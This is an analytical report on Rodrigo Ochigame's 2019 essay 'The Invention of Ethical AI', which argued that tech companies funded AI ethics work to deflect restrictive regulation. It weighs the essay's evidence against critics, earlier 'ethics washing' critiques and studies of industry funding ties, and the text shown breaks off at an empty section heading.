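# Rodrigo Ochigame's "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'" and the argument that AI ethics was used to avoid regulation

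## What the essay argues and where it came from

*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* is an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame, which the American news site The Intercept published on December 20, 2019. Ochigame, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that, to keep restrictive laws away from their products, large technology companies had promoted and paid for talk of ethical principles, responsible practices and removing bias from software. Ochigame called this talk "ethical AI" and described it as "aligned strategically with a Silicon Valley effort seeking to avoid legally enforceable restrictions". This report calls Ochigame's claim the deflection argument, though the phrase is not Ochigame's. "Ethical AI" in this sense includes a company's published fairness checklist, but it excludes some moral criticism of AI, such as a campaigner's call to ban police facial recognition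 on moral grounds.

Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group led by Joichi Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab. They left the group on August 15, 2019, immediately after Ito published an apology for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking underage girls. Some of that money had gone to the lab and some to Ito's own venture funds. Ito then resigned from his posts at MIT, from a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and from the boards of two foundations and the New York Times Company. The scandal was the occasion for the essay, but the deflection argument doesn't depend on it. Ochigame has since earned a doctorate at MIT and become an assistant professor at Leiden University, where they study the history and anthropology of computing.

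### Two institutions and a bad year

Ito was involved in two of the bodies through which AI ethics became a field. On September 28, 2016, researchers from Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google and its subsidiary DeepMind announced the Partnership on AI (PAI). According to Google DeepMind's announcement (2016), its purpose was to advance public understanding of AI and formulate best practices on its ethical problems. The first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to Conn (2016), in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*. Universities and nonprofits joined later, including the Media Lab. The founders also promised that PAI would not lobby governments, which eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported with the qualification "for the moment at least".

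The other body was the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, for which the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and others put up $27 million in January 2017. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) describes the fund's purpose as applying the humanities and social sciences to the development of AI. The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society were its anchor institutions.

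In March 2018 the public learned that a political marketing firm working for Donald Trump's campaign had obtained the private data of more than 50 million Facebook users, and that Google was supplying the Pentagon with computer vision software for combat zones. Over the following months, the public also learned of Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police departments, Microsoft's contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and IBM's secret work with the New York police on facial recognition and racial classification in surveillance footage. Thousands of employees at these firms protested or signed petitions. Campaign groups demanded laws banning some uses of these technologies.

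Ochigame argues that the companies tried to shift the discussion to ethics. Microsoft published principles for AI in January 2018. Facebook announced a bias-finding tool called Fairness Flow in May, Google published "responsible practices" in June, and in September IBM announced AI Fairness 360, a tool that checks data sets and models for unwanted bias. In 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics center in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million program on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. Many others issued AI principles too. Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, in which the number rose from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018.

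The dates do not quite fit the idea that companies turned to AI ethics in response to the scandals of 2018. Microsoft's principles came out two months before the first of that year's revelations, and the fund more than a year before. PAI came earlier still, so the 2018 uproar cannot have prompted the companies to found it. There was already criticism to deflect in 2016, however, when the news organization ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones.

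### The steps of the argument

Ochigame begins by distinguishing three kinds of regulation for a technology. Voluntary regulation sets no legal rules and leaves principles and good practice to the companies. Moderate regulation encourages or requires technical adjustments that do not cut significantly into profits. Restrictive regulation curbs or bans deployment. Ochigame writes in The Intercept that the industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third. Some of the biggest firms may even prefer moderate regulation to none, since they can more easily pay for the specialists that compliance requires.

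The essay's example is facial recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California, and Somerville in Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder legislation that would require technical measures such as tests for bias. Under voluntary regulation, a police department buys its software from a vendor with published principles. Under moderate regulation, the vendor must first test whether the software makes more mistakes on some groups' faces than on others'. In both cases the police get facial recognition and the vendor gets a customer, whereas a ban prevents the sale.

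The vocabulary of ethical AI suits the two outcomes in which companies can still sell the technology. It treats the trouble with facial recognition as carelessness, which calls for a principle, or as bias, which calls for a better data set. Someone who objects to the police being able to pick any face out of a crowd, however accurately, is not complaining about bias, so the objection drops out of the discussion unanswered.

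Ochigame defines moderate regulation by its cost to profits, not its legal form. The deflection argument is therefore consistent with companies asking for regulation, and Ochigame counts Microsoft's request as evidence for it. The definition also makes the argument harder to test, because a company fits the pattern whether it fights a bill or helps to write one. A company backing a limit that cost it real money would not fit, nor would a body of company-funded research that ended in calls for a ban.

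The fund's first director had been Google's "global public policy lead" for AI. The fund helped create the main academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing (now called FAccT), which Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored. Ochigame also lists research centers that had a technology executive or company researcher as a founder or head, including AI Now at New York University, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the independent Data & Society.

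Academics and nonprofits gave the effort credibility. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote in an internal email that the presence of MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union in PAI "practically ends up serving a legitimating function", because no nonprofit had any power there. Ochigame concludes from the money, the posts and this credibility that the promotion of ethical AI "has constituted a strategic lobbying effort", and that the effort to shape research succeeded whatever the individuals in it had intended.

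### What Ochigame saw and what they inferred

The first-hand evidence is mostly email. In late 2018 PAI's staff were drafting a statement on a California bail bill that would expand the use of pretrial risk assessment tools. This software scores how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be rearrested, and judges use it to decide whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues, whose research had led them to oppose such tools, objected that the draft treated the matter as a technical problem, and they urged Ito to leave PAI. Ochigame wanted a public exit and "a counter alliance", but the Media Lab stayed in PAI.

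Ito did not disagree with them, though. David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, had written to him proposing that search and social media firms regulate themselves through a body like the one Wall Street brokerages pay for. Ito replied that he had concerns about self-regulation. He wrote that the people at PAI "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that work badly, such as risk scores for bail. Ochigame notes that Ito regarded Siegel as a potential funder, and reads the exchange as a typical case of someone offering friendly criticism of rich men's businesses while also asking them for money.

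In January 2019 Ochigame and their colleagues joined a meeting between Ito and Suleyman. According to the account in The Intercept, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, and said that they had started out with nobler intentions. This account needs some care, because "whitewashing" is the only word Ochigame quotes from the meeting. Ochigame also quotes the message in which Ito planned the meeting. In it, Ito recalled that Suleyman had meant PAI to be "much more substantive", and added, "I think it's just taking the trajectory that these things take." Neither man answered requests for comment.

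If the account is right, a founding co-chair of PAI thought, little more than two years after its launch, that the talk of ethics had turned into a cover. That is strong evidence that it had. But Ito's message suggests that PAI wasn't set up for that purpose, since it describes a serious project that later weakened.

Another problem with the bail case, which Ochigame acknowledges, is that none of the major firms in PAI sold pretrial risk assessment tools, because the product was too controversial and the market too small. All five founding companies were in the facial recognition market. So Ochigame has inside documents about bail, where the companies had little to lose, but only outside information about facial recognition, where they had a lot to lose.

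Much of the remaining evidence was already public in 2019, including the dates of the company announcements, the sponsors of the conference, the executives' posts and the city bans. PAI's director had told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018 that the organization was merely "a resource to policymakers", and Ochigame could compare that with an email about the bail bill in which staff saw "room to impact this legislation". Facts like these establish financial ties, close relationships and some evasiveness about what counted as lobbying.

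Ochigame's claims about purpose and scale rest on inference. They write that "the majority of well-funded work" on ethical AI fits the industry's agenda, but give no count of projects or grants. They also describe AI ethics as a field "conjured by a corporate lobby", which doesn't fit well with their own history of it. In 2012, four years before PAI was founded, computer scientists at Microsoft published the paper that arguably opened the study of algorithmic fairness. Its lead author, Cynthia Dwork, told Ochigame in an interview that discriminatory advertising had long troubled her. Managers at Microsoft encouraged the work, she said, because the firm was developing a new advertising system and saw a commercial advantage in one "free of regulatory problems". Her account is more informative than the word "conjured" because it distinguishes a researcher's concern about discrimination from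 her employer's interest in avoiding legal trouble.

### Alignment, intent and success

The phrase "strategic lobbying effort" packs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is alignment, meaning that proponents of ethical AI recommended policies the companies already wanted. Ochigame supports this well for facial recognition and bail reform. But alignment has innocent explanations too. Computer scientists build fairness metrics because they know how to build metrics, and the result may suit Microsoft even if no one there asked for it. Funders also choose people whose views they already like, which produces alignment without changing anyone's mind.

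It is a stronger claim that companies promoted talk of ethics with the intent of heading off restrictive law. To prove it, one would want documents from the companies' policy and legal departments, but Ochigame had a university laboratory's correspondence. Green provides some support by quoting an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley, which found that people at ethics events there routinely framed ethics as the self-regulation "necessary to stave off increased governmental regulation". This suggests that people in the industry voiced the aim quite openly, but it doesn't show that five rival firms acted on it together.

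Ochigame calls the effort to shape academic research "extremely successful" but writes much less about law. Nothing in the essay shows that legislatures would have acted sooner or more harshly without PAI and the company principles. Lobbying can be real and still fail, and the four city bans passed in 2019, after most of those principles had been published.

Ochigame sets aside individual intentions, but the argument still has to show intent, because a strategy must belong to someone. If nobody at the companies had a strategy, the essay is left with a structural claim, that firms fund and amplify work they like until the field shifts in their favor. Ito's remark about a "trajectory" fits that claim at least as well as it fits a plan. The structural claim is weaker than the one in the essay's subtitle, "How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation", but it is much easier to believe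 on this evidence.

Ochigame concedes that the field has produced "useful and nuanced" work, particularly by humanists and social scientists, and believes that Dwork's intentions were honest. They also disclose that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, whose Omidyar Network helped to pay for the MIT-Harvard fund, also funds The Intercept. The same fortune thus helped to pay for the ethics talk and for the outlet that published the attack on it, so a work's funding source does not by itself determine its conclusions. *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection on the funding of AI ethics, reprinted the essay with a note that Ochigame had declined payment for it.

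### The Pentagon's principles

Toward the end, Ochigame extends the argument to the military. On November 1, 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, published recommended ethics principles for AI. Eric Schmidt, formerly executive chair of Google's parent company, chaired the board, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. The board cited the ethics research groups at Google, Microsoft and IBM, along with academics whom the MIT-Harvard fund had sponsored. It avoided the word "fairness", citing a Pentagon mantra "that fights should not be fair", and accepted that some systems would be "permissibly and justifiably biased" so that they could better target enemy combatants.

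Ochigame complains that this kind of ethics leaves no room to ask whether drones for targeted killing should be prohibited. The parallel with facial recognition holds here, because in both cases the discussion is about how to deploy the technology and never about whether to deploy it. The parallel holds less well on motive. The Pentagon is a customer, and Ochigame alleges that the principles would push it to buy more AI from Silicon Valley. Selling to a government department is different from trying to prevent legislation, and evidence of the first does little to support a claim of the second. The Pentagon did later adopt ethical principles for AI.

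### Earlier versions of the charge

By December 2019 the charge was already familiar, usually under the name "ethics washing". Green defines this as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Ben Wagner (2018) credits the term to Chris Marsden, who had used it at a conference in Cambridge on May 29, 2018.

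Wagner, who directed a computing lab at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, had already written that ethics was becoming the new form of industry self-regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept repeating how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for the fact that the health data of 1.6 million people had been shared with DeepMind without a legal basis. But Wagner spread the blame more widely than Ochigame would. He argued that governments that could not or would not regulate had turned to ethics as the easier option. His main example was the European Commission, which planned to base voluntary ethics guidelines on a charter of fundamental rights, and he asked why it did not simply enforce those rights. Wagner still saw a use for ethics, and proposed six minimum tests for a serious framework, including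 independent outside oversight and a clear statement of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law. Ochigame offers no such tests, and holds that no defensible claim to ethics can sidestep the urgency of legal restrictions.

Julia Powles, a legal scholar at Cornell Tech and New York University, had made the point about bias earlier, in a May 2018 talk in New York on what she called "seductive diversions" in the debate about AI. Researchers at MIT had recently found that commercial facial recognition did badly on African American women. Powles observed that the usual remedy, improving the software, makes it better at surveilling a group that already suffers discrimination. She argued that the narrow question of bias pushes out the larger one of whether to build the system at all, and whether people may refuse it. In December 2018, Powles and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published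 an essay on the theme, *The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*.

Powles had also criticized PAI by name. State regulation is often distrusted because companies lobby governments. Bodies that bring all the "stakeholders" together are supposed to solve this problem, but they give the lobbyists seats at the negotiating table. After years of watching internet governance, Powles predicted that everyone in such a body would be so absorbed in the process of participating that they would get nothing of substance done. Ito's complaint seven months later about watered-down statements seems to fit that prediction.

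In 2019 the charge reached larger audiences. In April the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had served on the European Union's expert group on AI, warned that companies were funding ethics research to stall regulation, as Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, trace the prominence of the issue to his criticisms that year. In May, seven months before Ochigame's essay, Yochai Benkler wrote in *Nature* that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society, and called for public funding of independent work. The passage appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don’t let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). Benkler was a director of that center, which anchored the MIT-Harvard fund at Harvard, so the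 funding did not stop him from publicly criticizing industry's influence on the field. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), a draft of which is dated December 1, 2019, treats ethics washing as a charge already in wide circulation.

Ochigame mainly added testimony. Wagner and Powles had reasoned from conduct that outsiders could observe, and Metzinger had watched an official expert group at work. Ochigame had worked in the laboratory that anchored the fund, and could quote what its director wrote to a billionaire and to his own staff about an industry body the laboratory belonged to. Ochigame also tied the charge to a specific account of which laws companies will tolerate, whereas earlier critics had mostly opposed "ethics" to "regulation" as if regulation were one thing. The testimony covers 14 months in one laboratory and its dealings with one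 partnership, but Ochigame used it to support a claim about an entire field. Some people in that field did not think the description fit them.

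## How critics and defenders of AI ethics replied

Within days of publication, people who worked on technology and ethics were arguing about Ochigame's essay on Twitter. Green names three who thought it oversimplified the story: Kate Darling, who studied robot ethics at the Media Lab; Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT; and Caroline Sinders, a designer and researcher. According to Green's summary, which doesn't quote them, they saw tech ethics as a broad movement that includes scholars and activists who expose and resist the harms of technology, and thought Ochigame had failed to acknowledge these scholars and activists.

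Others who did that kind of work sided with Ochigame. Safiya Noble, author of a 2018 book on racism in search engines, called the essay "All the way correct and worth the time to read". Lilly Irani, who studies the politics of technology work, wrote that "AI ethics is not a movement". Ruha Benjamin, author of *Race After Technology*, wrote that "many of us do not frame our work as 'ethical AI'". These endorsements carry some weight because Noble and Benjamin are the kind of scholar the essay's critics wanted Ochigame to acknowledge. But Green picked six people to illustrate a division, and we can't infer from six posts how opinion in the field was split.

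The Intercept got no comment from Ito, Suleyman or Microsoft before publication. Access Now, a human rights organization that belonged to PAI, resigned in 2020. Green quotes its explanation that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in PAI. Access Now also said it had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This supports the complaint by Ochigame's colleague that nonprofits had no power in PAI, but it doesn't show whether PAI prevented any regulation.

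Some commentators wanted the charge put more strongly. DataEthics' *Follow the Money* suggested that The Intercept's headline should have said Big Tech "buys" academia rather than "manipulates" it. "Buys" is closer to the structural version of Ochigame's thesis, because a purchase needs only money and a willing seller, not a plan to manipulate. A week after the essay, Karen Hao's *In 2020, let’s stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019), in MIT Technology Review, called for an end to ethics washing, complaining that companies had talked a great deal and changed little.

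### Two meanings of "tech ethics"

Green argues that the two sides meant different things by "tech ethics." Some people use the phrase for the whole public debate about what technology does to society, and others for the narrower, industry-led activity that carries the label. Tech ethics is a valuable movement in the first sense and a distraction in the second, so Ochigame could be right about Microsoft's principles and Darling right about the activists. Green adds that even within organizations "ethics" has four overlapping meanings: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. A manager who reports that a product has passed its ethics review may mean only that it meets compliance requirements.

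If Ochigame were writing only about the companies' discourse, the essay would not need to cover the opponents of that discourse. But the essay moves from "the discourse of 'ethical AI'" to AI ethics as a field, and then to most of the well-funded work in it. The field includes people who never took a company's side, and they are entitled to object when someone describes all of it as a lobby's creation. Critics and defenders still disagree about how much of the work serves the companies, which can't be settled by defining the term.

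Green observes that scholars who reject the ethics label end up working under it anyway, because grants, publications and policy influence increasingly come with it. Phan and colleagues similarly note that AI ethics "is broadly what the general public think we do". Green warns that counting radical critics as part of tech ethics gives credibility to a mainstream whose aims they reject. Darling's generous definition could therefore help the companies, whatever she intended, but the companies also get to define the term if critics stop using it.

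Some people in the field were already uneasy about the word "ethics" and looking for another name before Ochigame wrote. In late August 2019, the organizers of the next FAccT conference announced that they had received 291 paper submissions, 80% more than they had reviewed for that year's meeting. Raicu's *The "E" Word* recounts that Rumman Chowdhury, who led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, responded that, judging by the abstracts, "'ethics' (the term) is dead".

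### Conjured or co-opted?

The phrase "a field conjured by a corporate lobby" is historically wrong. Noble wrote about search engines and women in 2012. In March 2013 Latanya Sweeney, who directed Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, published a study which found that a Google search for a name given mostly to Black people was more likely to bring up an ad suggesting that the person had an arrest record. In February 2014 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, published civil rights principles for big data, and that year the Obama White House listed discrimination among big data's risks. In August 2014 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst released a legal article on how data-driven decisions can discriminate. All of this came at least two years before the companies founded PAI.

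Ochigame says the MIT-Harvard fund sponsored the conference's creation, but Phan and colleagues trace the conference to a workshop on fairness in machine learning that began in 2014. Moritz Hardt, one of the workshop's early organizers, was a co-author of Dwork's 2012 paper. The fund was helping to expand something researchers had already started.

Ochigame partly concedes the point, writing that "a handful of papers" had appeared earlier, "even if framed differently", and that lobbying "consolidated" academic interest from 2016. "Consolidated" is defensible, but "handful" is an undercount. Company money also supported some of the early work, though companies did not invent the subject. Dwork worked at Microsoft, as did Kate Crawford, who urged technologists to work with social scientists in a 2013 article on hidden biases in big data. Data & Society, which published a research agenda on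 algorithmic accountability in March 2014, started with a Microsoft grant.

Green's own account fits the dates better. He argues that companies co-opted criticism that activists, journalists and scholars had begun, and promoted a diluted version of it. He draws on research into how business took up organic food, recycling and breast cancer activism, which identified two conditions that make a movement easy to absorb. First, the movement has factions, and company funding gives influence to those willing to work with companies. Second, the problem seems to have a technical or commercial fix, which people can adopt while overlooking the structural changes needed. Criticism of biased software meets both conditions, and a toolkit such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 is the kind of fix the theory predicts.

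The co-optation account keeps most of Ochigame's political complaint while recognizing the work of Sweeney and Noble. It also gives scholars a reason to reclaim what companies captured from an older body of work, whereas they could simply leave a field that a lobby had invented.

### Bietti's defense of moral reasoning

Bietti made the strongest philosophical reply. She dated her draft nineteen days before Ochigame's essay, so she was answering the wider charge of ethics washing. She later expanded the argument for *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing* that Green edited.

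Bietti accepts most of the case against the companies. She objects to what she calls ethics bashing, in which critics who have seen the word "ethics" misused dismiss moral reasoning as a poor substitute for law, justice or political action. Those she criticizes include Paul Nemitz, who had asked which challenges posed by AI society could safely leave to ethics and which needed enforceable, democratically made rules, and the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics".

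She uses surveillance to show what these critics lose. Suppose three people agree that mass data collection is wrong. The first thinks people who feel watched censor themselves and develop less freely, but she might still accept some personalized services, such as targeted job offers, if they were empowering and equally distributed. The second objects to harms from collected data, such as discrimination, and will want rules that reduce them. The third thinks covert and unequal watching fails to treat people as equals, and will want to ban it or cut it to a minimum.

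The second and third positions correspond roughly to what Ochigame calls moderate and restrictive regulation. Whether to require a bias test or impose a ban therefore depends partly on which moral objection is strongest. Legislators who prefer law to ethics still face that question, because they have to decide which law to pass.

Following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Bietti also makes the more ambitious claim that law does not exist apart from the moral and political commitments people express in interpreting it. Nemitz needn't accept this claim to accept Bietti's reply to the critics, which depends only on the point that legislators need moral reasons for choosing one statute over another. A lawyer who thinks law and morality are separate can still agree with that point.

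She then uses moral philosophy against the companies' own ethics programs:

- They do little good for society, because management sets their limits. Apple, she reports, barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from making public appearances.
- They lose much of their value as inquiry. A philosopher who may ask whether software misidentifies Black faces, but not whether the police should have it, cannot follow the argument to its end.
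- Even sincere programs can persuade the public that someone has dealt with a problem, which makes alternatives harder to imagine.

Bietti concludes that morality "requires effective laws and robust external checks", and that ethics bodies should not depend mainly on company money. Her practical aims are much the same as Ochigame's.

Ochigame is not really an ethics basher. They wrote that big tech's money and direction had "proved incompatible with an honest exploration of ethics", which implies that an honest exploration is possible and worth having. Their case against pretrial risk assessment was also partly moral. They argued that records of arrests and convictions are poor evidence of how people behave, and they sided with a coalition of campaign groups that said "A person's freedom should not be reduced to an algorithm". The essay ends by demanding legal limits, which is also a moral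 demand.

Ochigame's claim that moral and political deliberation about computing "will remain subsidiary to the profit-making imperative" until legal restrictions exist is more open to criticism. Read literally, it means that the law must come before the deliberation, which would leave nobody able to say what the law should forbid. Ochigame's own experience suggests a better reading, that people can reason well without a law but their reasoning will have little effect. With no ban in force, Ochigame and their colleagues concluded that courts should not use risk scores, but the laboratory stayed in PAI anyway.

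### Useless principles, or the wrong arena

Luke Munn, a media scholar in New Zealand, criticized the principles themselves in a 2022 paper called "The Uselessness of AI Ethics". According to Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*, he points to more than 80 lists of principles from governments, companies, research groups and professional societies, most of them vague and many with no means of enforcement. Phan and colleagues quote him calling AI ethics "dangerous, hoarding expertise and funding" that ought to go to more effective work.

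Munn calls AI ethics principles "useless," while Ochigame thinks companies find them very useful for deflecting regulation. Both can be right if the principles fail to guide engineers but reassure legislators. Counting unenforced lists of principles supports only the claim about engineers. Munn's remedies also differ from Ochigame's. He wants people to examine the systems of oppression into which AI is introduced, and he wants clearer standards of accuracy, auditing and accountability. An accuracy audit resembles the bias tests Microsoft supported in Washington state, and Ochigame would count it as moderate regulation unless a vendor that failed the audit lost the sale.

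Several contributors to *Technology Ethics in Action* thought that ethics was the wrong arena. Lily Hu, who compares tech ethics with the history of human rights, distrusts moral language that avoids political and ideological battles. Green wants data scientists to openly embrace a politics of social justice. Salomé Viljoen's contribution is harder to reconcile with Ochigame's argument, because she treats law as contested in the same way as ethics and argues that law itself has structured the crises in technology. If companies can influence what "ethics" means, they can also influence how statutes are drafted. Ochigame recognizes this, since they suspect companies of wanting moderate regulation. The case therefore has to be for particular bans and limits rather than for law in general.

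### Critics who live from the problem

When Phan and colleagues reprinted the essay in 2022, they called it "a stunning example of speaking out". They also described their collection as a response to a growing trend of "ethics bashing". They use Bietti's term loosely, to mean criticism of the industry's ethics agenda in general. Ochigame is an ethics basher in that sense but not in Bietti's.

The editors' explanation depends less on a corporate plan than Ochigame's does. They describe ethics as a commodity and a form of capital that circulates between universities and companies. A researcher's work on ethics can lead to industry funding or a job. The university gains money, prestige and evidence of "impact", and the company gains a better reputation. All three can benefit without intending to mislead anyone. The editors add that the commodity keeps its value only while it has little effect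 on the business, and that researchers lose their posts and status once their criticism threatens a company's business model. Their example is Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher it dismissed in December 2020.

This account explains a lot, perhaps too easily, because it fits both a critic whom a company tolerates and one whom it fires. It would have more trouble explaining someone whose advice cost a company substantial money and who kept the job. Bietti mentions a milder case, in which the ethics board of Axon, which makes police equipment, recognized the importance of public oversight of facial recognition. The board's position fell well short of recommending a ban, but it went further than a plea for self-regulation. Phan and colleagues themselves grant that industry support has "enabled a great deal of high quality, independent scholarship".

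They apply the analysis to themselves. Their project began with a grant of 9,000 Australian dollars for early-career researchers, and they admit that the ethics of AI was an "eminently fundable" topic. The grant paid for catering and copyediting, but it helped mainly because its prestige let them ask other people for their time. It came from an academy that relies mainly on government grants and members' subscriptions, so a researcher can benefit from the subject without taking a company's money. Hu makes the point more generally, calling ethical tech institutions "parasitic on the continual moral failures" of the industry. In the same collection, Corinne Cath and Os Keyes draw on their experience as doctoral students to discuss industry funding, and write that "Critique does not avoid complicity". Even a widely read attack on AI ethics, such as Ochigame's, can earn its author a reputation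 in the field.

### Whose fault is it?

Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) makes a more hostile version of the charge. It likens AI ethicists to the bioethicists whom companies had earlier hired to legitimize their projects, and describes both as recruits to "the same propaganda mill". It dismisses as ridiculous the idea that such employers have a legitimate interest in ethics, which rules out mixed motives like those Ochigame found behind Dwork's work at Microsoft.

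Edward Harcourt, a philosopher and the interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, condemns ethics washing in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), comparing it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. But he worries that blaming AI can be a way for critics, and the rest of us, to excuse ourselves, which he calls "us-washing". He remembers a notice on a cash register at a railway station that told staff to smile when they gave change. He argues that people who made smiling part of the job should not be surprised that they went on to build chatbots that offer condolences. He thinks customers are implicated too, because they had already learned to treat other people as means to their own satisfaction, and that blaming only greedy producers would be "us-washing all over again".

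Harcourt writes about AI in general and does not discuss Ochigame. His examples are mostly products that people choose to use, but people awaiting bail hearings don't choose to have risk scores. His point still has some force in the bail case. When California's legislators wrote a bill to abolish cash bail, which they saw as unjust, they still needed some way to decide whom to jail, so they included risk assessment software.

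## Did company money shape the research?

The structural version of the deflection argument depends on what company money did to research. The money could have acted in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence:

- A company can choose researchers who already agree with it. To show this, one would compare the earlier work of the people it funded with that of the applicants it turned down.
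- It can change which questions researchers ask. Their topics should then shift after the money arrives, and shift more than those of similar colleagues without grants.
- It can alter or suppress findings. Drafts and correspondence would show this directly. Without them, one would check whether company-funded studies reach kinder results than independent studies of the same question.
- It can buy a good name and leave the findings alone. The research would then look no different, so the evidence has to come from legislators or the public, who would have to trust the company more because it pays for research.

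Most studies of whether company money shaped the research count ties between academics and companies. Money could influence research in any of these ways only if there were a tie, but finding a tie doesn't show that the money had an influence.

### Where the money came from

The essay's main example of funding is the MIT-Harvard fund. According to Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network committed $10 million each, the Knight Foundation $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta $1 million each. These commitments make up the full $27 million, so none of it came from the five companies that founded PAI. Ochigame is open about this, and points out that Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board.

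It does weaken one of the essay's claims, though. Ochigame asks how "five corporations, using only a small fraction of their budgets" came to frame so much academic work. The fund's money can't be part of the answer unless Hoffman was acting for Microsoft, and nothing in the essay shows that he was. The fund is better evidence for a looser claim, that people who had grown rich from technology paid for the study of its ethics. The three largest donors also planned to form a governing board with the Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center to distribute the awards.

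MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M* describes the first round of grants, which went to nine organizations for work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center were two of the nine, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*. Both also had seats on the fund's board, which is a conflict of interest for the universities, not for Google or Microsoft.

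Company money reached some of the other institutions in the essay. Besides Microsoft's grant to Data & Society, Ochigame reports in The Intercept that Microsoft, Google and DeepMind partly funded AI Now. Other ties were personal. One of the co-directors of Stanford's institute had been a vice president of Google, and a member of Amazon's board headed MIT's new computing college. These ties shouldn't all carry the same weight, because a sitting director of Amazon has a legal duty to the company, while a former Google executive no longer answers to Google. Ochigame doesn't report what conditions, if any, came with the grants.

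### Counting the ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, tried to measure how many AI ethics researchers had taken company money. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and recorded whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. They found 49 who had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015. They could establish the funding of 33 of those 49, and 19 of the 33 (58%) had received company money.

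The share among all AI faculty with known funding was also 58% (48 of 83). If companies had been singling out ethicists, the ethicists' share would probably be higher. The figures suggest that companies fund AI researchers in general, including those who write about ethics. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past employment, 32 of the 33 ethicists had a tie to a company, but on that measure an old internship counts the same as a large current grant.

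Abdalla and Abdalla also compare the technology companies with the tobacco industry. By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council had spent more than $130 million on independent science. The people who controlled the money, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine is addictive and sought out work on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. We know why because litigation made the tobacco companies' files public in 1998. Abdalla and Abdalla had no such files from Google or Facebook, and they explicitly do not claim that the companies set out to influence academia. They admit they chose the comparison partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. The comparison is a good guide to where to look for influence, but it isn't evidence that technology companies behaved the same way.

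Larger and more recent counts cover AI research as a whole. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch and Ruas examined the funding acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of papers acknowledged company funding and 51% acknowledged only public or nonprofit funding. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. These figures are a lower bound because authors don't always name their funders.

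Counting authors' employers gives a higher figure. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found at least one company-affiliated author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers about language processing, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.68% of all the papers had no academic author, so most of those with a company-affiliated author were collaborations with universities.

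None of these three studies measures whether company money affected conclusions, but nutrition researchers have measured this in their own field. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review which found that studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach a favorable conclusion as studies with no industry money. A similar review of AI ethics would be harder because much of the field is about what people ought to do. Reviewers can check whether a drink causes weight gain, but they have no agreed answer to use when judging a paper on whether the police should have facial recognition.

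### A skew in the topics

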